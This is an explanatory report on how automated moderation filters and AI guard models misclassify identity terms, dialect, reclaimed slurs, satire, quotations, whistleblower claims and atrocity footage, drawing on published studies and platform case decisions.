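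The researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives. Depending on the service, 6 to 27 per cent were neutral sentences containing an identity term, up to 10 per cent were reclaimed slurs and 1 to 7 per cent were dialect. These shares depend on what the datasets contained, so the low figure for dialect does not mean that its speakers are rarely affected. In 2 to 13 per cent of cases, the researchers judged that the post was hateful and the dataset's label was wrong.

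Shortcuts of this kind also let abuse through. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that holds back chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. They sent over 107,000 comments to private channels that only the research team could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful messages. On one dataset of implicit hate, which expresses contempt without using slurs, it missed 94 per cent.

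The researchers then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs. AutoMod blocked all of them. To test whether it also blocked acceptable speech, they had the language model GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest.

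Those last two figures come from sentences generated by machine to contain sensitive phrases, so they don't measure how much harmless chat AutoMod blocks. Across the main datasets it passed 84 per cent of benign messages. But it held back "All LGBTQ people should live freely" and let through a message saying trans students should be kept in a separate class because they disgusted the writer. Twitch's guidelines explicitly allow sensitive words in an empowering sense when the intent is clear, so AutoMod failed here to apply a reasonable policy.

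Changing the threshold would not correct this. If harmless messages with sensitive words score higher than hateful messages without them, a higher threshold will release the hateful ones first. The filter is ranking messages in the wrong order, and it is unlikely to do better if it reads each one in isolation. AutoMod appears to read them that way, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether Shukla and colleagues sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones.

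### Filters on what AI systems write

Companies also use filters to check AI-written text before users see it. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran five filters on more than 540,000 short texts and about 24,000 longer ones, most of them summaries of films and television episodes. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the false positive rate for texts about the group by the overall rate. A result of 2 means the filter wrongly flagged acceptable texts about that group twice as often as acceptable texts in general.

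Most groups, including some dominant ones, scored above 1 on most filters. Anthropic's Claude, working from a moderation prompt, flagged about 25 per cent of acceptable longer texts about men, compared with 8 per cent of all acceptable longer texts. These results concern what a text is about, regardless of who wrote it, whereas the dialect studies concern how people write.

Films about men may contain more fighting, and many of the wrongly flagged summaries did describe violence, though of a kind rated suitable for teenagers. The template sentences from Dixon's team avoid this problem because only the identity term changes. OpenAI's filter flagged harmless template sentences with gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender terms at 3.6 times the overall rate. The ratio was 1.8 for straight people and close to zero for the other groups. Proebsting and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained its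 filter on templates of this kind, which apparently worked for every category except sexual orientation.

The filters also flagged texts about different groups under different categories. They were more likely to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay or straight people as sexual, and texts about religions other than Christianity as hate. Some of Google's scores were high because its service also scores topics such as health and religion, and the researchers used the highest score in any category. A high "religion" score for a text about a mosque is accurate, so blocking the text because of it would be the customer's mistake.

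Dialect can lead filters to block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image generators' filters on five non-standard dialects of English. One filter over-flagged harmless requests in African American English, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful requests phrased in the dialect's grammar. Over-flagging blocks the dialect's speakers, and missed requests could leave anyone targeted in that dialect with less protection.

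### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it targets use to express pride or solidarity. Reclaimed slurs are especially hard for a filter to classify because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and hateful from another, and the text alone may not show who is speaking.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the affected communities to label 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here a homophobic slur) and the b-word (aimed at women). Twenty-one people recruited through professional networks such as Black in AI completed the task, and at least five labelled each post. The labellers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

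*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) used these posts to audit nine systems. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI. The last three are guard models, language models trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety or content policy. Four others were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and the ninth was Perspective, which Jigsaw is retiring. The audit compared each system's verdict on a post, reclaimed or derogatory, with the majority view of the community's labellers.

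Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a rule that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that rate, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones.

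WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every derogatory one. AllenAI designed it mainly to judge conversations with chatbots, but the researchers gave it free-standing posts, so a platform that used it this way would be partly responsible for the errors. Llama Guard's errors are harder to excuse. Its hate rule covers text that demeans or dehumanises people, which a reclaimed slur does not do, yet the model often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word under that rule.

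With ShieldGemma, the written policy was part of the problem. It prohibits racial slurs by name and allows positive references to a protected group, without mentioning reclaimed use. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

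In this test, precision and recall (the detection rate) refer to reclaimed uses instead of violations. A score of 1 is perfect.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. ShieldGemma estimates how likely each post is to break the policy, and the new wording lowered that estimate by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more posts of both kinds could fall below the threshold. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, though the larger drop for reclaimed uses may reflect a slight improvement. A rule that called every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's F1 even with the new wording.

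All the systems performed worst on the n-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the community less often than chance would predict. Chance and Chang argue that Black users therefore bear the heaviest burden. They may be right, but the community's labellers also agreed with each other least about the n-word, and inconsistent labels pull any system's measured agreement towards zero. With only 100 posts per slur, a score slightly below zero could also be due to chance. The labellers also had an advantage over the filters, because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group when they answered the question about reclamation. These caveats don't account for WildGuard's result, because a filter that flags everything doesn't distinguish between uses.

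The eight language models in the audit also belong to families from 2024 or earlier. The audit shows what a platform still using them could expect, but it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

### Errors by language

Dialect and language problems can overlap. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that widely used language-identification software was more likely to mistake African American English for another language. A platform that uses such software to choose a classifier may send a post in African American English to one trained on the wrong language.

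In languages with few labelled examples, a filter may rely on a handful of listed words and flag too much, as when a rule treats every use of "shaheed" as praise for terrorism. It may also fail to recognise abuse and flag very little. Hartmann and colleagues note that most tests of hate speech filters use English, and that tests in other languages, such as Hindi and Arabic, often show worse performance.

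A filter can achieve high precision by flagging very little. *SingGuard* (2026) compares its guard model with rivals on two multilingual tests. Several rivals achieved high precision by flagging little in languages other than English, and so missed much of the unsafe text. Suppose a filter meets 1,000 violations in Maltese, flags ten posts and is right about all ten. Its precision is 100 per cent, although it has missed 990 violations. A regulator comparing precision across languages might think this was the platform's best filter. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of 11 guard models and moderation tools, avoids this problem by reporting recall alongside the false positive rate.

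A filter's score also depends on the test. In the SingGuard comparison, WildGuard's F1 score was 0.77 on one multilingual set of prompts and 0.55 on another, which contained toxic prompts collected from real use. A single score for "multilingual performance" is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will treat a particular language.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets in several languages and found that full automation would either remove large amounts of acceptable speech or miss much of the hate. Performance varied substantially between languages, but a common error was mistaking offensive tweets for hate. Among the 0.5 per cent of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38 per cent contained swearing or aggression but did not attack a protected group. GPT-5.1, a much newer model than those in the reclaimed-slur audit, could also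 catch most of the hate only with very low precision.

The models were better at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful than at classifying them as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2 per cent by score. If 0.5 per cent of tweets were hateful, a platform that removed that whole top slice would take down 32,000 of every million tweets, of which about 2,500 (8 per cent) would be hateful. Sending the same slice to human reviewers makes much more sense, but only if the platform employs enough people who read the language. For the six languages with staffing figures, the study estimated that reviewers working with the best publicly available models would prevent only 24.5 per cent of users' exposure to hate speech.

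## Why do filters mistake satire, quotation and condemnation for the real thing?

Like slurs, other words can change in force depending on who is speaking. For example, the sentence "Immigrants are ruining this town" could appear in four posts. A resident writes it in a neighbourhood group and means it. A reporter writes that a councillor told a meeting, "Immigrants are ruining this town." A nurse from abroad writes, "'Immigrants are ruining this town.' A patient told me that today while I changed his dressing." A joke account in the voice of the town's long-dead founder, himself an immigrant, posts only the sentence.

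Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. The resident uses the sentence to make a claim about immigrants. The reporter mentions it to report what a councillor said, and the nurse mentions it to condemn what a patient said. The parody is harder to place, because the founder's account appears to use the sentence but is meant as mockery of people like the resident.

A filter that receives only the text has some chance of classifying the reporter's and the nurse's posts correctly, because they contain quotation marks and name another speaker. But the founder's post is identical to the resident's. Readers can use other cues to tell them apart, while the filter must give both the same score and will misclassify one of them.

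| Cue | What a reader of the parody knows | Does a text filter usually receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The account impersonates a dead man | Rarely, though the platform has the account's details |
| Audience | Its followers expect jokes | Rarely |
| Preceding text | It is replying to a call for deportations | Sometimes |
| Shared knowledge | The founder was an immigrant | Only if the model learned it in training |

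### Condemning hate by repeating it

Counterspeech is speech that opposes hateful or false claims, and it often has to repeat them. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is an early test of whether filters can handle this. It contains 3,728 short English texts covering 29 situations, including 173 that quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." Each text stands alone, partly because most hate speech models of the time classified single texts.

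Perspective correctly passed only 15.6 per cent of these denouncements. Two research classifiers built on Google's language model BERT passed 26.6 and 32.9 per cent. A commercial filter called SiftNinja passed 79.8 per cent, but it passed almost everything else too. It caught only 7.9 per cent of open statements of hatred such as "I hate [group]", while Perspective caught 98.6 per cent. Perspective also passed just 3.8 per cent of harmless sentences that contained a negation, such as "No [group] deserves to die."

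Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, used less artificial material, pairing hateful or false statements with replies by experts, recruited participants or ordinary social media users. When they asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, it mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate and 23 per cent of those to misinformation. When they asked it instead whether the text was hate speech or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 8.9 and 10.2 per cent of the replies, respectively.

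GPT-4 was more likely to flag a reply wrongly when it had confused mention with use. It wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of those replies, compared with 4.5 per cent of the rest. This makes it likely that the confusion caused the wrongful flags, but doesn't prove it, because some replies may be hard to interpret on any test.

A false positive rate of 9 per cent can matter a lot when replies condemning hate outnumber the hateful comments. Suppose 100 hateful comments draw 300 such replies. GPT-4 caught 80 per cent of the hateful statements in this test, so at the same rates it would flag 80 of the comments and about 27 of the replies. About a quarter of the flagged posts would be objections to the hate.

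GPT-4 also wrongly flagged writers who had taken some care. It misread 25 per cent of replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 10 per cent of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is more severe, so a filter that reacts to severe words will penalise them. (The gap for hate speech looks larger, at 29 against 7 per cent, but the higher figure could be just two wrongful flags among seven replies with quotation marks.) Replies containing "please", "correct" or "mRNA", words that suggest a patient explanation, were more likely to be misread than replies with blunt words such as "lies" and "fake news".

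Newer models do much better on clear cases. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on the HateCheck texts. Each scored above 95 per cent on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of acceptable texts passed. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 denouncements that quote hate, or 15.6 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for Perspective. However, the texts have been public for years, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

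MiniMax's explanations show that it often recognised the quotation. In one, it flagged a text for repeating a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". The prompt was only to judge whether a text was hateful and included no rule about quotation, so a platform that used such a prompt would share the blame for the result.

Filters can also flag an AI system's own refutation of a hateful claim. *DART* (2026) describes a method for training language models to recognise when differences between groups matter to an answer. In the cases where hate scores rose most, the training raised the share of appropriate answers from 61 to 91 per cent, but it also raised the share flagged by a hate detector from 28 to 68 per cent. Rewriting the answers reduced the flagged share to 46 per cent. These worst cases don't give a general error rate, but they show that rewording has limits, since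 a reply often has to name the group and the claim it is refuting.

### Recognising satire

Satire often imitates the material a filter is meant to catch, and it may contain no quotation marks. *WISE* (2025) notes that classifiers trained to separate satire from real news often detect fake news too, because satire and fake news share patterns of language. They differ in intent, which the text may not reveal.

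*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models could tell satirical from factual sentences in Romanian news. The researchers replaced parts of each sentence with English, German, French or Italian, as Romanians abroad often do in speech, and people checked a set of 391 sentences. On this set, models from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 families scored between 55 and 61 per cent on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent if satire and fact were equally common.

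Two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Luna, scored 71 and 68 per cent on the original Romanian sentences, so mixing languages was only part of the difficulty. Further training on labelled examples helped more than using a newer model, raising the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 62 to 73 per cent on the checked set.

This test was very hard because each model saw only one sentence at a time, with the names of people, places and organisations removed. Removing names kept the models from learning that certain politicians usually appear in jokes, but it also removed much of the shared knowledge that makes satire recognisable. A sentence about a minister who promises to live on the minimum wage might be news or a joke depending on the minister. The scores are good evidence that models struggle without those cues, but weak evidence about how they would judge a whole satirical article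 from a known publication.

The better scores after training also call for some caution. Smådu and colleagues cite earlier research in which satire detectors learned to recognise the style of particular publications instead of satire itself. A detector like that would be little help to someone who posts a home-made meme.

### Meta's satire exception

In the best-documented dispute over satire, a Facebook user posted a version of a popular cartoon on 24 December 2020 in which a sweating figure cannot decide which of two buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered the figure's face, and the buttons read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." According to the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme*, one human moderator judged that the cartoon broke the hate speech policy, and another that it broke a policy against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook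 removed it for being cruel and insensitive, then upheld the removal on appeal under the hate speech policy without telling the user that the grounds had changed.

In 2021 a majority of the Board ordered Facebook to restore the cartoon, which they read as an attack on a government that denies a genocide while also justifying it. A minority thought the user might agree with the statements, and held that satire may be ambiguous but its target should be clear. The majority replied, in effect, that satire loses its force if people have to announce it.

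The written policy was also at fault. Facebook dropped the humour exception to its hate speech rules in 2020, saying it could not define what people find funny in a way that would work at scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire but did not include it in its public rules. Meta (2023) explained the original removal by saying that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". A user reading that would have had no reason to argue on appeal that a post was satirical. Engadget's *Facebook will add 'satire exception' to its community standards* reports that Facebook agreed to add the exception to its public rules after the decision.

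Meta has removed satire that its own published rules allowed. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerns an invented exchange on X, posted to Instagram in July 2023, in which a fictional user defends Hitler and the Ku Klux Klan and Musk replies, "Looking into this." Meta removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations, although by then that policy allowed satire that attributes offensive words to someone else to mock or criticise them. Meta restored the post only after the Board asked about the case. It is unclear from the Board's account whether a machine or a person made the mistake.

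It is just as unclear who or what was responsible for the removal in the Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections*. In August 2024 a user put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, then running for US president and vice-president, on the poster for *Dumb and Dumber*, which shows the two men pinching each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the picture under a ban on sexualised images meant to degrade someone, then conceded that such pinching does not count as sexual activity. The Board called the picture "instantly recognizable" as satire. In 2021 it had advised Meta to give reviewers enough time and local knowledge to judge satire. Meta reported that it had done so, but the Board noted that it had not published evidence.

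The role of software is clearer in the removal of a cartoon showing Colombian police beating a man. Meta had added the cartoon to its database of banned images, so matching software flagged every new copy, The Verge reported. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 per cent won. The software matched the image correctly, but the decision to ban the cartoon was wrong, and the software repeated that mistake each time somebody shared it.

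### A warning mistaken for a threat

Videos that condemn something harmful can also be removed. In September 2026, some teenagers in the United States were arrested or charged over a trend for sinister clips of the Cat in the Hat, a children's book character, outside homes and schools. Some of the clips included threats. In *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, Illingworth (2026) describes posting a TikTok video on 15 September to warn about the trend. TikTok removed it for breaking its guidelines and restored it a couple of hours after an appeal.

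This is one person's account, and Illingworth does not know whether anyone at TikTok watched the video before its removal. The mistake more likely came from a machine than a person, since TikTok attributes more than 96 per cent of its removals in early 2026 to automation, but that is only a general rate. Illingworth argues that the system correctly detected the threats against schools that filled the video, but responded to them wrongly. This is the use-mention problem in another medium. The removal did harm even though it was quickly reversed, because by Illingworth's account a TikTok video gets most of its views in its first hours.

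Mistakes like this barely affect TikTok's official accuracy figure, because TikTok counts any action that nobody successfully appeals as correct. Illingworth reports that, in the EU in the first half of 2026, users appealed about one in twenty of TikTok's enforcement actions and won 51 per cent of those appeals, so about 2.6 per cent of all actions were reversed. TikTok gives the precision of its automated moderation as 0.97, which implies an error rate of 3 per cent. The two rates may not cover exactly the same decisions, but they are close, which suggests that the 0.97 largely reflects how few people appeal.

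### Would people do any better?

People misread satire too. Two moderators and the Oversight Board itself disagreed about the two-buttons cartoon. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because the campaigners they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful, and one called it "a value judgment thing".

Human disagreement is a much weaker defence for filters' mistakes on quotation and condemnation. Five trained people labelled each candidate text for HateCheck, and at least four agreed with the intended answer for 99.4 per cent of the texts. Röttger and colleagues had written the texts to be clear, so people would surely agree less about real posts. But human disagreement cannot be the reason a filter wrongly flags most of the denouncements when people agree almost perfectly about them.

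A more serious objection, which Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge, is that abusers can hide behind a quotation or a joke. When they gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, some examples and an instruction to reason step by step, its false positive rate on replies to hate fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent. The share of real hate it caught fell only from 80 to 78 per cent. But the people who wrote the hateful statements had no reason to disguise them. Once abusers learn that a filter spares quotations, they can add quotation marks, and the test did not measure how much hate would then get through.

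Mockery can also harm people other than its apparent target. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour politician welcomes refugees even if they commit rape. Satirists commonly attribute an absurd version of an opponent's views to the opponent, and here the technique portrayed refugees as rapists. Meta left the video up, but the Oversight Board ordered its removal as hate speech against refugees, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page.

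A parody can also deceive people outside its intended audience. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) concerns an eight-second clip of Péter Magyar apparently raging about automated campaign calls, which Meta also left up. Regular followers of the account might recognize a caricature, but a stranger who sees the clip alone might take it as news. In a comment on the case, EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checkers, argued for an informative label wherever such a video could reasonably mislead a significant part of the public. A label suits this problem better than removal because it gives strangers the missing context and keeps the joke available to its audience. A label would do little about the refugee video, which insults refugees even when viewers know it is fake.

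## What happens to whistleblowers, witnesses and minority claims that prove true?

A label can help with parody because the platform knows the context that strangers lack. But when a factual claim is new and disputed, the platform's staff may not know whether it is true. Suppose a nurse posts that a newly approved drug is making patients bleed, while the drug regulator still describes it as safe. On the same day, someone who has never seen the drug makes up the same story and posts it. The two posts may match word for word, and the patient records that would show whether the drug is causing the bleeding are in a hospital.

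Platforms often judge such claims by whether they agree with health authorities, fact-checkers or other established sources. This test works for most claims, because those sources are right far more often than the people who contradict them. But it fails for true claims that the authorities have not yet accepted, and a filter that applied it perfectly would flag every one. The nurse's post would be allowed only after the regulator revised its advice, but the regulator may need reports like the nurse's to make that revision.

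### What removal gains and loses

If 30 of 1,000 claims that contradict the consensus later prove right, a rule that removes all 1,000 stops 970 false claims but also removes all 30 true ones. An auditor who counts the true claims as errors would still put the rule's precision at 97 per cent, and an auditor who checks only whether each post broke the rule would put it at 100 per cent.

The rule stops about 32 false claims for each true one (970 ÷ 30). It does more good than harm only if the average true claim would have done less than 32 times as much good as the average false one does harm. An early warning about a dangerous drug could easily exceed that ratio, while a correct guess about a celebrity's illness would not. Nobody knows in advance what share of claims is true, but if it were only 3 in 1,000, the ratio would be about 332 and the case for removal would be much stronger.

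Labelling changes the calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each claim would reach 1,000 readers without a warning label and 500 with one. Suppose also that 100 of the claims could cause serious physical harm within days, and that one of those 100 is true.

| What the platform does | Readers reached by false claims | Readers reached by true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 970,000 | 30,000 |
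| Removes all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels all 1,000 | 485,000 | 15,000 |
| Removes the 100 dangerous claims and labels the rest | 435,500 | 14,500 |

A label that has the same effect on true and false claims is no better than removal at telling them apart, but it leaves the post with some readers. This helps because the harm from a false rumour grows roughly with the number of people who believe it, while a true warning may need to reach only a few people who can check it, such as a journalist or a doctor who has seen the same symptoms. A platform can also remove a label later, while the post is still up and the author still has followers.

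Labels can be nearly as severe as removal, though. Facebook reported that people who saw its warning labels on Covid-19 posts did not go on to view the content 95 per cent of the time (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*). At that rate, labels would leave only 1,500 readers for the 30 true claims. The real effect may be smaller, because Facebook did not say how many people would have opened the posts without a label.

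There is still a good case for removing some claims. A person who reads that drinking bleach cures Covid-19 may act on it before any correction arrives. Rosen gives this claim as an example of the hundreds of thousands of posts that Facebook had removed by April 2020 because they could lead to imminent physical harm. Platforms also cannot exempt everyone who claims to be a whistleblower, because people who invent accusations would use the label to avoid the filter. Sincere people may also have misunderstood what they saw. AI systems' reports of wrongdoing need checking too, since they can also be false.

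### The origin of the coronavirus

Facebook's policy at the start of the pandemic resembled the last row of the table. According to Facebook's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020), the company removed false claims about cures, treatments and the severity of the outbreak. It left theories about the virus's origin to fact-checkers because such theories did not directly cause physical harm.

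On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other bodies, Facebook added the claim that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to its list of claims to remove. It described the listed claims as debunked and warned that it might remove groups and accounts that shared them repeatedly. On 26 May 2021, 107 days later, it stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made, citing ongoing investigations.

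The origin of the virus remains in dispute, so Facebook did not suppress a proven truth. Its mistake was to write a policy that treated the question as settled too early. The same list included the claim that vaccines cause autism, for which the evidence was already very different. The ban also covered only the claim that people made the virus, which is just part of the dispute. A natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory too.

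### How one verdict reaches thousands of posts

Human fact-checkers rate a story, and Facebook's matching software applies their verdict to copies of it. In March 2020, Rosen reports, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles, an average of 10,000 posts per article. In April the figures were 50 million posts and 7,500 articles.

If fact-checkers had been wrong in one article in a hundred that March, and those articles had matched an average number of posts, the software would have mislabelled about 400,000 posts. Matching should also make errors easier to correct, because changing one rating could clear all the copies, provided somebody is willing to change it.

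### The BMJ and the vaccine trial

On 2 November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran some of the sites for the main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Its source was Brook Jackson, an experienced trial auditor who had worked at Ventavia for two weeks and supplied dozens of internal documents. *Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022) reports that, from 10 November, a "missing context" warning appeared on the posts of readers who shared the article on Facebook. Some readers could not share it at all. Facebook also told people that repeatedly sharing "false information" could push their posts lower in the news feed.

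A person at Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that Meta pays, reached the verdict. *The British Medical Journal Did NOT Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports* (Miller, 2021) disputed that the flaws disqualified the trial's results or that anyone had ignored them. Coombes and Davies write that the fact-check did not identify a factual error in the investigation and that its web address contained the words "hoax-alert".

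*Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter* (Miller, 2021) sets out a serious defence of the fact-checker. Jackson's allegations concerned only 3 of the trial's 153 sites, which the BMJ's headline did not mention. Anti-vaccine activists were sharing the article as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. Lead Stories had asked Pfizer, Ventavia and the American drug regulator for their side, whereas the BMJ contacted them only after publication. Lead Stories chose the mildest rating available, which is meant for true content that may mislead.

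Much of that supports adding context. But the BMJ had not made the claim the fact-check's headline denied. Bruckner, a campaigner for transparency in medical research, points out that the journal never argued that problems with about 1,000 of 44,000 participants discredited the entire trial. The fact-check also noted that Jackson did not "express unreserved support" for Covid vaccines, which is irrelevant to whether the trial site kept proper records. A short label saying that the allegations concerned three sites would have helped readers more than a warning that linked the article to false information.

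It is harder to tell who was responsible for the reported blocks on sharing. According to Miller, a "missing context" rating does not restrict a post's reach, and Lead Stories did not choose a stronger one. But the administrators of one private group, for people with neurological problems after vaccination, received a notice that the article was "partly false". Meta's system or staff probably made a separate mistake between the fact-checker's rating and that notice.

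The BMJ asked Lead Stories to withdraw the article, and Lead Stories refused. Meta referred the journal back to Lead Stories, saying that fact-checkers were responsible for ratings. In January 2022 readers were still having trouble sharing the investigation. An appeal to the fact-checker that issued the disputed verdict is a poor safeguard, especially for whistleblowers. They often know about only one site or department, so a critic can nearly always say that context is missing.

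Established sources can also run into such filters. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told the BMJ that Instagram restricted its account for two weeks in October 2021 for supposedly breaking rules on false content. Cochrane suspected that users had filed hostile reports over its review of ivermectin, a drug that some people promoted against Covid-19, and that automated systems had mishandled those reports. Instagram never explained the restriction, so the cause is uncertain. Lead Stories had alerted Meta to the problem.

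### Leaked documents

Some filters block documents because of how they became public, whether or not they are genuine. In October 2020 the *New York Post* published stories about the contents of the laptop of Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for US president. Twitter made the newspaper delete tweets linking to the stories and stopped everyone else from sharing the links. It relied on a rule against distributing hacked material, which it had written to keep hackers from spreading stolen documents on the platform, as Russian military intelligence had done in 2016.

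Twitter's staff made this decision. In *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, Roth (2023), a former senior safety official at Twitter, told Congress that the staff had only public reporting to go on and that the laptop story looked a lot like the 2016 operation. Roth advised keeping the articles out of Twitter's recommendations while the staff learned more. The written policy did not provide for that milder step, so Twitter followed the policy strictly and blocked the links. Software then applied the decision to every user who tried to post them.

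Twitter acknowledged the error within about a day. TheWrap's *Twitter Reverses ‘Wrong’ Policy on Hacked Materials* reports that, under the new rule, Twitter would label such stories and remove hacked material only when hackers or people working with them shared it directly. *Former Twitter executives deny being pressured by Democrats* (Amiri and Ortutay, 2023) reports that the former executives denied that Democrats or law enforcement had pressured them. When that article appeared, its publisher, the Associated Press, had not independently verified the *Post*'s story. Whether or not the story was true, Twitter was wrong to block a newspaper's reporting merely because it suspected hacking.

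A similar dispute followed in September 2024, when the journalist Ken Klippenstein published a file that Donald Trump's campaign had compiled on JD Vance, the Republican candidate for vice-president. The file reportedly came from Iranian hackers. X (formerly Twitter) suspended Klippenstein and, according to Engadget's *X suspends journalist Ken Klippenstein after he published J.D. Vance dossier* (2024), automatically blocked other users from posting the link.

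X and Meta gave different reasons for acting, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). X objected to Vance's home addresses and most of his Social Security number, while Meta blocked the newsletter under its policies on hacked material and foreign interference. Klippenstein replied that the post on X contained only a link, and that anyone could buy the personal information. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, he adds that Google also restricted the file and that nobody was calling it fake.

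X had the stronger reason, because publishing someone's address can put them in danger even when the document matters to voters. Redacting the private details could have met X's objection but not Meta's, which was about where the file came from. Meta's rule makes stealing documents before an election less rewarding for foreign governments, but it also keeps genuine documents from voters. Both companies publicly defended their actions, so these were disputes about policy rather than software errors.

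The cause of another removal that month is unknown. On 29 September 2024 a religious group posted a YouTube interview with Marcus Allen, an FBI employee who had accused the bureau of retaliating against him. YouTube took it down almost at once, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2024). The FBI had by then restored Allen's security clearance and awarded him back pay, which gives his complaint some weight. But the committee's Republican chairman was asking YouTube why it had removed the video, and whether a person or an automated system had done so. Such cases are hard to classify from outside, and this one is weak evidence that YouTube was suppressing whistleblowing.

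### Footage of atrocities

Filters usually check footage of atrocities for violence or terrorist propaganda, not for accuracy. A genuine recording of a massacre contains violence and often the killers' own flags and slogans.

In April 2020 Human Rights Watch checked links to 5,396 posts and videos that it had cited since 2007 as evidence of abuses. Its report *Video Unavailable* found that 619 of them (11 per cent) were no longer available. Of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos that the Syrian Archive had saved by June 2020, 361,061 (21 per cent) were no longer on the site. Its sister project for Yemen found that 14 per cent of the YouTube videos it had saved were gone.

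These counts include all missing items, some of which users had deleted or made private themselves. Error messages rarely gave a reason, so the counts don't show how many items were wrongly removed. They also leave out anything that disappeared before researchers found it. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020. Automated systems flagged 93.4 per cent of those, and YouTube took down about half of the flagged videos before anyone had watched them. If any of those videos contained evidence, investigators never saw it.

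Human reviewers and software both play a part in these removals. Until March 2020, YouTube said that people reviewed material its software had flagged as terrorist or extremist before removing it. When the pandemic began, it allowed its systems to remove some content without review. Shared databases can spread a decision to other platforms. By July 2020 the big platforms' joint database held more than 300,000 hashes of supposed terrorist material, and Human Rights Watch thinks small companies probably block matches automatically because they cannot afford individual reviews. It also says that a shortened or sped-up video can get past this matching. An investigator who uploads an unaltered copy, the most useful kind as evidence, is more likely to be blocked.

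Facebook's figures from the same quarter suggest that it found few of its errors through appeals. The company removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda" and restored 22,900 after an appeal and another 199,200 without one. Successful appeals therefore accounted for only about one in ten restorations. Nobody outside Facebook can tell how many of these posts were evidence of abuses.

Removing videos of violence can deprive courts of evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. European prosecutors have used videos and photos from social media in at least ten successful cases linked to war crimes in Iraq and Syria. In July 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, found an unusually clear video of an air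 strike in Yemen that had killed dozens of civilians. It had been on YouTube for years and disappeared the day after he found it. Waters never learned why, but the Yemeni Archive had kept a copy.

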